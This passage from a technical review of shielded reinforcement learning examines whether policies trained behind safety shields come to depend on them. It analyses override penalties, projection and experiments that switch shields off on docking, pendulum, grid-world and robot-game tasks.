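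The shield must also stay the same throughout training. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks this condition because it continuously adapts to newly collected data. A human who orders recalls would also break it if they ordered a recall in one situation but not when the same situation arose a month later, or if their orders depended on information missing from the state.

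Finally, each training episode must start inside the safe set, and the policy must run behind the same shield after training, so the theorem does not cover a policy whose shield is removed.

### The tie between a proposal and its replacement

In the equation for the filtered environment, the proposal a appears only inside φ(s, a). Two proposals that lead to the same executed action therefore have the same value, and a blocked proposal has the value of its replacement:

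Q(s, a) = Q(s, φ(s, a))

Suppose a vehicle's reward at each step equals its speed, and a shield caps that speed at 5. One policy always proposes a speed of 5 and another always proposes 9. Under either policy, the vehicle travels at 5 and earns a reward of 5 at every step, so both policies are optimal and the theorem applies to both. If the shield fails, the vehicle stays at 5 under the first policy but accelerates to 9 under the second.

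| Proposed speed | Reward behind the cap | With an override penalty of 0.1 | If overrides stop the vehicle | Speed if the shield fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 4.9 | 0 | 9 |

The reward alone does not train the policy to stop proposing 9. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) acknowledged that if the learner credits a blocked action with the reward of its replacement, an optimal policy can include unsafe choices, and "the agent never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions". The paper concludes that the shield has to stay active after training.

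A tie between a blocked action and its replacement affects the best policy only where the replacement is the best safe action. If the shield replaced a proposed speed of 9 with 2, the policy would earn more by proposing 5. Ties that affect the best policy are likely when the reward increases towards a limit and the shield returns the action exactly at that limit, as a shield that makes the smallest possible correction routinely does.

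The theorem does not imply that a policy will depend on its shield, since the policy that proposes 5 is just as good as one that does. The starting weights, the exploration method and the update rule determine which one training produces.

### Breaking the tie

An override penalty of 0.1 lowers the reward for proposing 9 to 4.9, so 5 becomes the only best proposal. Behind a perfect shield, any penalty above zero has this effect in principle. The penalty had to be large in the earlier three-route example because that shield let most of the forbidden flights through, whereas the speed cap blocks every proposal of 9.

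The penalty also leaves the best achievable return unchanged, because a policy that proposes the best safe actions never triggers the shield and so is never penalized. The speed example needs no penalty if the fallback controller stops the vehicle instead of capping its speed. The override then reduces the reward by 5, so training strongly favors proposing a speed of 5.

These comparisons assume that the policy proposes exactly the speed it aims for. During training, many algorithms explore by scattering proposals around the aim. Behind the cap, a policy with this noise gets more reward by aiming too high. If the proposals follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a policy that aims at 5 proposes less than 5 half the time. The shield cuts the other half back to 5, so the executed speed averages about 4.6. A policy that aims at 9 almost always proposes more than 5, so its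 executed speed averages 5.

The table below gives the aim that earns the highest average reward when the noise stays at this level. If engineers later turn off both the noise and the shield, the vehicle travels at the speed in the right-hand column.

| What an override does | Best aim |
|---|---|
| Caps the speed at 5 | As high as the policy can propose |
| Caps the speed and deducts 0.1 | As high as the policy can propose |
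| Caps the speed and deducts 0.1 × (excess speed)² | About 5.9 |
| Caps the speed and deducts 1 × (excess speed)² | About 4.8 |
| Stops the vehicle, which earns 0 | About 3.7 |

A flat penalty of 0.1 breaks the exact tie but fails here, because aiming at 5 costs more through noise than the penalty takes away. It starts to work only when the noise has shrunk to roughly a tenth of its original size. The penalties that grow with the square of the excess follow the form that Markgraf and colleagues use for smallest-correction shields:

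penalty = w · ‖proposed action − executed action‖²

The weight w sets its strength.

Penalties can still hurt in practice. In one grid world from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, the only learner to find the optimal path offered the shield a ranking of three actions and received no penalty. Markgraf and colleagues tested a navigation task in which the best route passes close to obstacles, and the on-policy algorithm A2C did slightly worse with penalties than without. Exploration noise may be part of the reason, since a policy that learns near a boundary will cross it by accident and be penalized.

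### Gentle and costly corrections

The speed example suggests that a policy should come to depend more on the shield when corrections are gentle than when they sharply reduce its reward. If an override barely reduces the reward, training gives the policy little incentive to stop proposing the unsafe action. If an override ends the mission or hands control to a much worse controller, the policy loses reward each time and so has an incentive to propose something else. This prediction is derived from the value equation and an invented example. Oh and colleagues neither state nor test it.

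It applies only when the learning algorithm connects the loss to the proposal that caused it and the policy triggers the shield often enough during training to learn from that loss. A shield that imposes a loss when it blocks a proposal can also make a policy overcautious, as when the best aim is 3.7 and the limit is 5.

Krasowski and colleagues provide some indirect support. They trained five algorithms, ten runs each, to stabilise a simulated quadrotor. One shield replaced an unsafe action with a randomly chosen safe one, and another moved it to the nearest safe one. Random replacement is usually the larger disturbance, and the policies trained behind it needed the shield significantly less often and earned more reward on average.

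This fits the prediction, but other explanations are possible. Random replacements make the learner try a wider range of safe actions, which may have helped it learn the task faster. The quadrotor's target position also lay well inside the safe set, so a policy that had mastered the task would rarely approach the limits. The comparison counted overrides with the shield on, which doesn't measure how the policy behaves with the shield off.

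### Recording the proposed or the executed action

In the theorem, "action" means the action the policy proposes. The convergence proof assumes that the algorithm records this proposal with the resulting reward and next state.

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record an override. The table shows each one for a proposed action of 9 that the shield cuts to 5, with a penalty of 0.1 where the method includes one.

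| What the algorithm records | Stored action and reward | Effect on the estimate for proposing 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 9 earned 5 | Ties with 5 |
| Proposed action with penalty | 9 earned 4.9 | Falls below 5 |
| Executed action | 5 earned 5 | No update |
| Both | 9 earned 4.9, and 5 earned 5 | Falls below 5 |

Recording the executed action provides no evidence about 9, so a table of values keeps its starting entry for 9. If that entry is too high, Q-learning may also raise the values of neighbouring states, because its update takes the maximum over all actions in the next state, including those the shield always blocks. For learners that choose from a menu of permitted actions, Krasowski and colleagues describe a correction that takes the maximum only over the actions on the menu. This keeps the values of the permitted actions accurate, but the learner still learns nothing about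 the forbidden ones.

A policy can learn about a blocked action without executing it. In its "informed" setting, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* gives each blocked action a reward of −100 and updates the action's value accordingly. For example, if the shield always stops a vehicle from travelling at speed 9, the policy still learns that 9 is a bad speed to propose.

Krasowski and colleagues suggest that recording the proposed action suits on-policy algorithms and recording the executed action suits off-policy ones. In their quadrotor experiments, averaged over all five algorithms, recording the proposal with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest overrides, whether the shield substituted the nearest safe action or chose a replacement at random. Recording executed actions, alone or together with penalised proposals, seemed to help only when the shield chose the nearest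 safe action. It lowered performance when the replacement was random.

### How projection can remove the learning signal

Moving an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, known as *projection*, causes the action aliasing described earlier. If a policy behind the speed cap proposes 9, the vehicle travels at 5, and it would still travel at 5 if the policy proposed 8.9 or 9.1. An algorithm that improves the policy in small steps therefore has no basis for raising or lowering the proposal.

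When a policy sets several controls, it loses the signal only in the direction that the shield corrects. If the policy commands both speed and heading, and the shield changes only the speed, the policy can still learn to steer. Where several limits meet, the shield may correct in several directions at once, and the policy loses more of the signal.

If engineers treat the shield as part of the environment, the critic's estimates become flat across the blocked proposals. Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this with one state of a simulated quadrotor. They trained a critic and then adjusted the proposed action in 50 small steps, but the proposals never entered the safe range. The best action lay inside that range, yet the action executed after projection was still not the best one. The theorem's optimality claim therefore holds for a policy that has reached the optimum, but a policy that improves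 in small steps may not reach it.

Alternatively, engineers can make the shield the last layer of the policy and calculate how changes in the proposed action alter the executed one. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both arrangements. But where the shield turns all nearby proposals into the same action, the calculated effect is zero. *Escaping from Zero Gradient* (2021) traces this to the tight coupling between the policy update and the projection, and proposes an algorithm that separates the two. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020), leaving the shield out of the calculation generally biases the update.

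Markgraf and colleagues compared the two arrangements using TD3, an off-policy algorithm whose policy outputs one definite action per state. Several runs with the shield inside the policy failed to converge, while all runs with the shield in the environment converged. They attribute the difference to errors in the critic. A perfect critic would be flat across the blocked proposals, but a real one has small slopes that can still move the policy.

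The two remedies also differ in how close to the edge of the safe range they leave the policy's proposals. One adds a term for the distance between the proposed and executed actions to the policy's training objective. This can pull an unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe range but no further. The other trains a second critic to predict future override penalties, which can move proposals further inside the range. A policy that proposes actions on the edge is safe without its shield only as long as it makes no errors, so the second remedy should leave more margin if the shield fails.

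### When the shield has a gap

A shield with a coverage gap lets through some unsafe actions along with every safe one. The value equation for the filtered environment then takes its maximum over this larger set, so the best policy uses an unsafe action whenever one of them has a higher value than every safe action.

Of the three claims, safe learning no longer holds, because the system can leave the safe set. Optimality holds only among the policies the shield permits, so the best policy may not be safe. Convergence still holds if the shield applies a fixed rule in every state the system can reach. An algorithm that explores enough will then find a gap in the shield that increases reward, for the same reason that it would find the best safe policy if the shield had no gaps.

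A shield can also err by blocking safe actions, and *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) warns that these can include optimal ones. Krasowski and colleagues accept some of this error by design, since their shields block any action they cannot verify as safe. Such a shield keeps the safety claim but may lower the best return the policy can achieve. A real shield can both block some safe actions and let some unsafe ones through.

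Suppose the speed cap does not work on one stretch of road, so a vehicle there can travel at 9 and earn 9 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, travelling at 5 forever is worth 50 and travelling at 9 forever is worth 90. The best policy would give up all reward for up to five steps to reach the uncovered stretch and stay there. A gap can therefore change behaviour well outside the area where the shield fails, much as the uncovered route did in the three-route example.

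Random gaps in the shield break the tie between proposing 5 and proposing 9 in favor of 9, the unsafe speed. If the cap fails to act on 1 percent of steps, a policy that always proposes 9 averages 5.04, slightly more than the 5 it would get by proposing the limit. An override penalty of 0.1 reverses this, but only while the cap misses fewer than about 2.4 percent of unsafe proposals. If the shield stops the vehicle instead of capping its speed, proposing 9 is better only when the shield misses more than 55 percent of them. Corrections that remove a lot of reward therefore protect against random misses much better than corrections that remove little.

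Training can correct a policy's use of a gap only if the resulting harm reduces the reward. If travelling at 9 sometimes causes a crash that ends the episode, the policy loses its future rewards and may learn to slow down, though not necessarily to a safe speed. On the uncovered stretch, with the same discount factor, the best policy would still travel at 9 as long as the crash risk was no more than 8.9 percent per step. If the harm falls on someone else and the reward does not count it, as when a simulated aircraft enters a no-strike area missing from its shield's map, training does not teach the policy to stop.

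## Experiments that switch the shield off after training

Behind a shield, a safe proposal and a blocked one can earn the same reward, so researchers cannot predict from theory which one a trained policy will make. They have to switch the shield off to find out. Hamilton and colleagues did this as part of a study of 880 policies. Some shield-trained policies worked as well without the shield as with it, while others failed most of their runs. Many completed the task without the shield but broke its safety limits.

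### The design of the ablation study

An ablation study removes parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes. Hamilton and colleagues at Vanderbilt University, Parallax Advanced Research and the US Air Force Research Laboratory began theirs because they distrusted earlier results. When they re-ran published comparisons of safe and ordinary reinforcement learning, they found that in some, the safe method had started from easier positions or was the only one whose settings had been tuned. Once they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

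They therefore fixed the settings in advance and trained ten policies in each of 88 conditions. The ten policies differed only in random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the random choices during training. The pendulum task used only the implicit simplex shield, while the docking tasks used all four designs. They ran every combination with both PPO and SAC.

In the pendulum task, the policy has to hold a pendulum upright for 200 steps. In the two- and three-dimensional docking tasks, a spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from another and has to come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 metres per second. Arriving faster counts as a crash. The policy earns a reward of 0.0125 for each metre closer it gets and 1 for docking, and it loses 1 for crashing, drifting out of bounds or running out of time. The shield enforces a speed limit that tightens as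 the spacecraft approaches.

The policies trained in up to five configurations:

- no shield, with a reward for the task only
- no shield, with a penalty for breaking a safety limit
- a shield, with no penalty
- a shield, with an override penalty
- a shield, with the executed action stored in place of the proposed one

The override penalty was 1 in the pendulum task, where a good step earns about 5, and 0.001 in the docking tasks. After training, the researchers froze each policy and tested it 100 times with the shield on and 100 times with it off. Each average covers ten policies and therefore 1,000 runs.

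### Success with the shield on and off

These are the success rates for PPO with the implicit simplex shield.

| Task | Override penalty | Shield on | Shield off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2D docking | No | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| 2D docking | Yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 3D docking | No | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 3D docking | Yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The pendulum policies lost nothing because they no longer depended on the shield, which never intervened during their tests even when it was on. The reward is highest when the pendulum stands upright, far from the limit, so a policy that earns a high reward also stays safe. In docking, the policy is rewarded for closing the distance and gets that reward sooner by approaching faster, which pushes it towards the speed limit.

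Switching the shield off hurt performance most clearly in 2D docking, where the success rate of policies trained without a penalty fell by 58 percentage points. Training with the penalty reduced the drop to 27 points but also lowered success with the shield on. In 3D docking, policies trained without the penalty succeeded only about half the time with or without the shield, while those trained with the penalty did well either way.

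A drop in success when the shield is switched off does not show that training behind it made a policy worse. PPO policies trained without a shield, for the task reward alone, docked in only 27 percent of unshielded 2D runs, slightly less often than the shield-trained policies. They too did much better with a shield on. Both groups flew too fast, and the shield slowed them down. Policies trained without a shield but with a penalty for speeding docked in 93 percent of unshielded runs. The shield-trained policies had flown under a speed limit throughout training, but nothing had penalized them for proposing to go faster.

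Hamilton and colleagues write that only policies trained behind a shield can become dependent on it. But their test for dependence, a marked drop in return and success when the shield is switched off, would also classify these policies, which trained without a shield, as dependent, because it detects that a policy needs a shield but not why.

### Dependence that forms "sometimes"

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that policies sometimes become dependent on a shield. They attribute the variation to the random seed and say that some of the ten policies in the affected conditions did not become dependent, citing the larger standard deviations in those conditions as evidence.

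For success rates, this evidence is weaker than it looks. Each run either succeeds or fails, so the standard deviation follows directly from the average success rate p:

standard deviation = √(p(1 − p))

At a success rate of 0.34, the standard deviation of success is 0.47 however the successes are divided among the seeds. Ten policies that each dock a third of the time would produce this figure, and so would three or four that nearly always dock and six or seven that nearly always fail. The returns are more informative. Switching the shield off in 2D docking raised their standard deviation from 0.4 to 15.4, but this figure combines differences between policies with differences between runs of the same policy. It is plausible that dependence on the shield varies with the seed, but the averages are not enough to determine how many of the ten policies were dependent.

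This matters to anyone who has to approve a single policy, because the average of 0.34 may not be close to the result of any of the ten. It also makes small differences in the average weak evidence. The fall from 0.50 to 0.44 in 3D docking is smaller than the drop that would result if one policy went from always succeeding to always failing.

### Docking while breaking the speed limit

A docking counts as a success if the spacecraft arrives at a safe speed, even if it flew too fast earlier. The researchers counted speeding separately, as violations of the safety limits. This table gives the PPO results for all four shields, with violations per flight when the shield was off.

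| Task and shield | Success on → off, no penalty | Violations, no penalty | Success on → off, with penalty | Violations, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, explicit simplex | 0.85 → 0.83 | 155 | 0.88 → 0.89 | 1 |
| 2D, implicit simplex | 0.92 → 0.34 | 148 | 0.73 → 0.46 | 148 |
| 2D, explicit ASIF | 0.96 → 0.23 | 127 | 0.93 → 0.80 | 153 |
| 2D, implicit ASIF | 0.96 → 0.19 | 115 | 0.95 → 0.77 | 156 |
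| 3D, explicit simplex | 0.60 → 0.55 | 134 | 0.94 → 0.93 | 1 |
| 3D, implicit simplex | 0.50 → 0.44 | 152 | 0.89 → 0.92 | 1 |
| 3D, explicit ASIF | 0.68 → 0.54 | 133 | 0.89 → 0.89 | 6 |
| 3D, implicit ASIF | 0.03 → 0.00 | 90 | 0.03 → 0.00 | 78 |

Without a penalty, the policies in every row broke the speed limit dozens of times per flight once the shield was off. Those from the 2D explicit simplex condition docked almost as often as they had with it on, but they were speeding for about two thirds of the flight, so they still depended on the shield for safety. In 2D docking with an ASIF, the penalty raised the success rate without the shield to nearly 80 percent, but the number of violations also rose slightly.

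In the last row, the shield overrode the policy at every step, so the policy had no influence on the flight and could learn nothing from it.

### Why the override penalty worked unevenly

The penalty cut violations from more than 130 per flight to about one in 3D docking behind either simplex shield, but it had no effect on violations in 2D docking behind the implicit simplex shield.

The returns suggest an explanation. Hamilton and colleagues' penalised configurations deduct 0.001 for each step on which the shield intervenes and at least 0.1 for each step above the speed limit. In most of the docking conditions, unpenalised PPO policies had average returns between about −18 and −36 with the shield on. Only the speed deduction is large enough to produce such returns, so the spacecraft must have kept exceeding the limit even while the shield was correcting it. In those conditions, a policy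 trained with penalties would have lost at least 0.1 for many of the steps on which it pushed against the limit.

Behind the 2D implicit simplex shield, the unpenalised return was about +2, so the shield held the limit. A penalised policy lost only 0.001 per override, while closing at 0.4 metres per second earns 0.005 per one-second step. A flat penalty this small gives a policy little reason to aim below the limit, as in the earlier example of exploration noise behind a speed cap.

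SAC shows a similar pattern. In the three 2D conditions where the shield kept SAC within the speed limit, the penalty did not reliably reduce violations. In the three simplex conditions where speeding continued behind the shield, the penalty cut violations from about 400–490 per flight to 26–59. This explanation is inferred from the published averages and assumes that both deductions applied during shielded training. The researchers left the effect of penalty size to future work.

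### Whether gentle corrections lead to greater dependence

If gentle corrections encourage dependence, policies trained behind an ASIF should lose more when the shield is switched off than policies trained behind a simplex shield. They did in all three pairs of PPO conditions that allow the comparison without a penalty. The ASIF policies lost 73 points and the simplex policies 2 with explicit shields in 2D, 77 and 58 with implicit shields in 2D, and 14 and 5 with explicit shields in 3D. The ASIF policies also spent a larger share of their unshielded flights above the speed limit.

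The penalised policies also fit the prediction. In 2D docking with the shield on, they still triggered about 200 overrides per flight with either ASIF and about one with the explicit simplex shield.

However, the implicit simplex policies in 2D also lost 58 points, so the type of correction cannot be the only cause. Without a penalty, even the explicit simplex policies kept triggering about 240 overrides per flight in 2D. Losing control to the fallback evidently reduced their reward too little to change what they proposed. Hamilton and colleagues instead attribute the advantage of simplex shields to more varied training data. A simplex shield intervenes only at the last moment, so the policy explores more freely, whereas an ASIF's small corrections produce many near-identical samples. The paper recommends the explicit simplex design for training, but its results cannot separate this explanation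 from the one based on reward.

### SAC and the storage of executed actions

Hamilton and colleagues report that dependence on the shield was more common with PPO than with SAC. The docking results give this claim little support, because SAC policies succeeded in at most 11 percent of runs in any condition, with or without a shield, so removing the shield could hardly lower their success rate. The researchers note that the docking rewards were chosen with PPO in mind. SAC policies trained behind a shield without a penalty did exceed the speed limit heavily once the shield was off. In the pendulum task, SAC learned well, and the averages for its unpenalised shield-trained policies imply a single failure in 1,000 unshielded runs.

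Storing the executed action affected the two algorithms very differently. PPO is on-policy, so its updates go wrong when the record is filled with the shield's replacement actions. Its pendulum policies needed about 28 overrides per run with the shield on, and without it they kept the pendulum within its limit for only 65 of the 200 steps on average. PPO's docking policies succeeded in at most 3 percent of runs. SAC is off-policy, and its pendulum policies did well with the shield on or off. The finding that pendulum policies lost nothing without the shield therefore depends on what the algorithm stores as well as on the task.

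### Removing the shield while learning continues

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) reports a more encouraging result, but its policies kept learning after the shield was removed. The experiments used six small grid worlds in which the agent cannot see everything it needs to know. In one, it crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it is, and in others it evades a faster robot or intercepts one before it escapes.

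A *state estimator* tracks every situation the agent could be in, given what it has observed. The shield lets the agent choose an action only if, in all of those situations, the agent could still avoid disaster and eventually reach the goal.

The researchers trained policies behind this shield for 1,000 episodes with REINFORCE, then removed it either suddenly, by switching it off completely, or gradually, by applying it with a probability p that they lowered from 1 to 0 as training went on. The table shows the number of violations across 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six tasks, with at most one violation counted per episode.

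| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield kept on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

After sudden removal of the shield, policies committed about half as many violations as policies that had never had one, and after gradual removal they committed almost none. Both groups also collected more reward than the never-shielded policies, and the gradual-removal group's reward was close to that of policies that kept the shield.

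The figures for sudden removal also provide evidence of dependence. The shield prevented all violations in the first 1,000 episodes, so the 1,867 violations must have occurred in the other 4,000, a rate of about 47 percent. Policies trained without a shield had a rate of 63 percent over their whole training. Carr and colleagues say that a policy whose shield is removed suddenly has relied on it too much and must then learn to avoid some unsafe actions.

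### What could reconcile the two experiments

The most important difference is probably that the policies behind the 502 violations kept learning, with thousands of unshielded episodes in which to correct themselves, while the docking policies were frozen. If a vehicle's shield fails in use, its policy can't correct itself either, unless the vehicle can learn safely from its mistakes during the mission.

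The rewards differed as well. In three of the six grid worlds, the penalty for a collision, a trap or an escaped target was 1,000, as large as the reward for reaching the goal, so unsafe actions were heavily penalised once the shield was off. The unpenalised docking policies lost no reward for speeding during training, so further training without a shield might have slowed them down only enough to avoid a crash.

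The grid-world rewards were also sparse, so the agent earned little or nothing until it reached the goal. This made the never-shielded policies easy to beat. In the maze, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average without a shield, but reached the exit after about 47 with one. In another task, never-shielded policies learned to wait in a corner, which gave a return of about −100 when the best possible was 991. Early training behind the shield led policies to the goal, and they could still use what they had learned after it was switched off. The docking policies earned a little reward for every metre, so they had less need of a shield to find the target.

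The type of shield may matter too. A menu prevents a policy from experiencing forbidden actions, but gives it no reason to prefer them. An ASIF that trims excessive speed back to the limit can reward a policy for requesting speeds above it. If so, a policy trained with a menu would choose forbidden actions after the shield is removed because it hadn't learned to avoid them, while one trained with an ASIF would choose them because training had reinforced them. Neither experiment tested this directly, and they differ in too many respects for a comparison to isolate one cause. Freezing the grid-world policies when the shield is removed, or continuing to train the docking policies without one, would separate the effect of further learning from the other differences.

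### Other removal tests

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hamilton, 2022), a dissertation, includes the ablation study as a chapter and lists an extension of it under future work. It is not an independent replication, and a limited search found none. Several other studies have removed shields in different settings.

The snake-game experiments in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* cast doubt on penalties as a general remedy. When all the policies played without a shield, the one trained without a shield did best, ahead of even the policy that had received −100 for every blocked action. This shield blocks an action if its risk is too high relative to the safest alternative, so at a junction where every route is nearly safe, it can still block the slightly riskier ones. A policy that learns from the blocks therefore learns the shield's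 ranking of routes more than the actual danger.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, designed a training method specifically so that the shield could come off. Their shield measures the robot's safety margin, such as its distance from an obstacle, and limits how much of it the robot may use up in one step:

next margin ≥ ρ × current margin

If ρ is 0.9, a robot 10 metres from an obstacle must still be at least 9 metres away after the next step. The robot can approach the obstacle, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. Like an ASIF, the shield makes the smallest correction that satisfies the rule. The researchers also add a safety term to the reward and calculate it from the proposed action, so an unsafe proposal lowers the policy's reward even though the shield stops the robot from carrying it out.

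In 2D navigation, Yang and colleagues found that policies trained with the shield alone did markedly worse once it was off, while policies trained with both the shield and the safety reward did not. They then ran policies trained with both on a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, which avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a runtime shield. This is evidence that a policy can still behave safely after the shield is removed as planned, but the tasks were slow and engineers could write the safety margin as a formula.

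To succeed without the shield, policies thus needed something from training that the shield alone did not provide, either a penalty for proposing unsafe actions (Yang and colleagues) or experience of near-collisions (the robots of Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, described earlier).

Other recent work assumes that the shield will stay on after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots for adversarial games, calls it critical to use the same shield in training and deployment, because the policy learns to work with it. *FAITH* (2026) suggests that policies not trained through the shield may propose more unsafe actions. Shielded training might therefore reduce unsafe proposals while the shield is on but leave the policy dependent on it.

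### Training with random outages

The gradual removal of the shield by Carr and colleagues resembles training with random outages. Whenever the shield was off, the policy could take an unsafe action and be exposed to the consequences. A designer who wanted to keep the shield in use could instead hold the outage rate constant, so that the policy never learned to rely on the shield's corrections.

Whether this would work depends on how the reward counts harm. In the earlier speed-cap example, random failures of the cap favoured proposing 9 over the limit of 5, because the reward counted only speed. Suppose instead that the cap fails on a fraction q of steps, and each step at speed 9 then carries an expected harm that deducts c from the reward. A policy that always proposes 9 earns on average

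5(1 − q) + q(9 − c) = 5 + q(4 − c)

Proposing 5 always earns 5, so outages favour the safe proposal only if c is greater than 4. The outage rate affects only the size of the difference in reward between the two proposals. With c at 10 and outages on 1 percent of steps, proposing 9 lowers the average reward by just 0.06 per step, which ordinary variation in the reward could easily hide.

The grid-world tasks met this condition because violations substantially reduced reward. The effect of outage training also depends on what the policy can observe. If its inputs include a signal that the shield is working, it can learn to be cautious only when the signal is absent. If the shield then failed without changing the signal, the policy would continue to act less cautiously.

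### What a simulated switch-off can show about a failure in use

Switching off a shield in simulation tests only what the policy does when its own proposals take effect. If a frozen policy speeds in a simulation that gives it perfect information, there is little reason to expect it to slow down with worse information.

A good result supports a much narrower conclusion. The docking tests began with the spacecraft at rest and at least 100 metres from its target, which are milder conditions than a shield failure during the approach would present. In 2D docking with an implicit ASIF, even the penalised policies triggered an override on about 40 percent of steps, so a failure at a random moment would often happen while the policy was pushing against the limit. At full thrust along one axis, the spacecraft gains about 0.08 metres per second with each step, so it could go from 0.4 to more than 0.8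 metres per second within five steps of the failure.

A real failure may also affect more than the shield. Hamilton and colleagues gave their policies complete information about the spacecraft's state, and Carr and colleagues kept the state estimator running after they removed the shield. If a vehicle's shield and policy share a navigation sensor, one fault can both disable the shield and corrupt the policy's input.

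Shields can also fail by intervening too much. In 3D docking, the implicit ASIF overrode the policy at every step. PPO policies trained without a shield but with a penalty for speeding docked in 80 percent of runs with the ASIF off and in only 3 percent with it on. A test that only switches the shield off would miss this kind of failure.

The number of test runs also limits what these experiments can show. If a policy completes 100 unshielded runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Pooling runs from ten policies does not help, because policies trained from different random seeds can behave differently and a vehicle carries only one of them. A stronger test would use the exact policy intended for use in the vehicle and switch the shield off at random moments, including during overrides. It would also include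 shields that stick on or respond late, and record safety violations separately from success.

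## Experiments that compare shielding in training with shielding only at deployment

Switching off a shield shows how a policy behaves alone, but engineers who fit a shield usually mean to keep it on. They have to choose between training the policy with the shield and adding the shield only at deployment, which is simpler and lets them reuse an existing policy. An experiment that favours shielded training could show that it produces a better combination of policy and shield, or that it produces a policy that is safer by itself. The published comparisons give fair support to the first claim but hardly test the second.

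### A touchdown game between robots

*Turning Safety into Competence* contains the most direct comparison. Two four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a simulated field measuring 5.2 by 3 metres, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The robot that was closing faster is at fault for a collision. In an asymmetric version, one robot attacks a line and the other defends it until time runs out.

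The researchers built the shield first. They trained a fallback controller against a simulated adversary that tried to force the robot into a violation, and they trained a network to estimate whether the robot could still stay safe after a given action. The shield passes a proposed action if the estimate is good enough. Otherwise it searches for the nearest acceptable action, and hands control to the fallback controller if it finds none. The researchers then trained the robots' policies behind this shield with a multi-agent form of PPO and no override penalty.

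Four comparison methods trained without the shield. Early termination ended the episode at a violation, and a second method deducted a penalty from the reward. The other two, constrained policy optimization (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian, tried to keep the expected number of violations within a set limit. The researchers tested each of the four without a shield and again with the same shield added for the test. The full comparison covered nine methods, with five policies trained per method. In a round-robin tournament, every method played each version of the game 31,200 times.

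In the table, each arrow points from the result without a shield to the result with the shield added. A safe game is one in which the robot broke no safety limit.

| Training method | Symmetric: won (%) | Symmetric: safe (%) | Asymmetric: won (%) | Asymmetric: safe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the shield, shield kept | 76.5 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 87.9 |
| Early termination | 56.0 → 51.3 | 84.2 → 87.6 | 68.1 → 46.0 | 69.7 → 69.1 |
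| Reward penalty | 52.8 → 53.5 | 75.9 → 89.2 | 51.4 → 41.6 | 68.9 → 76.6 |
| CPO | 37.6 → 40.5 | 65.3 → 84.3 | 22.3 → 30.6 | 46.9 → 71.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 37.2 → 44.6 | 69.1 → 91.5 | 63.0 → 49.5 | 67.6 → 75.7 |

In the symmetric game, adding the shield at deployment raised the share of safe games by up to 22.4 percentage points, and two of the four methods ended up about as safe as the shield-trained policies. Their win rates changed by at most 7.4 points. Although a robot that causes a violation loses the game, most of the remaining losses had another cause. With the shield added, the PPO-Lagrangian robot broke no limit but still failed to win in at least 47 percent of its games. The shield-trained robot failed to win only 23.5 percent of its games for any reason.

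In the asymmetric game, adding the shield often lowered the win rate. The early-termination policy's win rate fell 22 points, with no gain in safety. The reward-penalty and PPO-Lagrangian policies each gained about 8 points in safety, but their win rates fell 10 and 13.5 points. Only CPO, which had done worst before the shield was added, improved on both measures.

These differences are large compared with the variation between training runs. In the asymmetric game, the best win rate with a shield added only at deployment was 49.5 percent. This was 28 points below the shield-trained policies, whose five runs had a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The shield-trained policies' lead over early termination without a shield is less certain, because it is only about 9 points and the win rates of the five early-termination policies had a standard deviation of 12.5 points.

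### Why an added shield can cost wins

The researchers' explanation is that policies trained without the shield never learned to work with it. In some situations they keep proposing unsafe actions, so the shield intervenes repeatedly and disrupts their play. Policies trained with the shield encounter these interventions throughout training and learn tactics that avoid unnecessary ones. Oh and colleagues cite earlier control studies that similarly found that a policy that doesn't account for its shield can repeatedly push towards a limit and get pushed back, which engineers call chattering.

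The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not publish override counts for the touchdown game, so nobody can check whether a shield added only at deployment intervened more often than one also used in training. Practice may also account for part of the gap. The researchers saw feints and abrupt stop-and-turn moves earlier in policies trained behind the shield, and they suggest that these policies could work on tactics instead of learning the limits by crashing. The policies' training opponents were shielded too, so training games probably lasted longer. Longer training might let unshielded policies catch up if practice is the main cause, but it would not help if the cause is unfamiliarity with the shield.

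The results also show that a learned shield's reliability depends on the policy it supervises. In the asymmetric game, violations occurred in 12 percent of games when the shield supervised the policies trained behind it, and in 23 to 31 percent when the same shield supervised the others. A learned shield sometimes misjudges an action, and a policy that needs blocking more often gives it more chances to err. An error rate measured with one policy may therefore not hold for another.

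The researchers also extended the perfect-shield theorem to two-player games. They define a policy's *exploitability* as how far its result falls below the value of the game when it faces the opponent best able to beat it. They prove that if both players have perfect shields, a pair of policies in equilibrium behind those shields is also in equilibrium among all safe policies, so no safe opponent can exploit either one. This holds because a perfect shield leaves safe actions unchanged. Any safe strategy that could beat the policy was therefore already available to the opponent in the shielded game, where by assumption nothing beat it.

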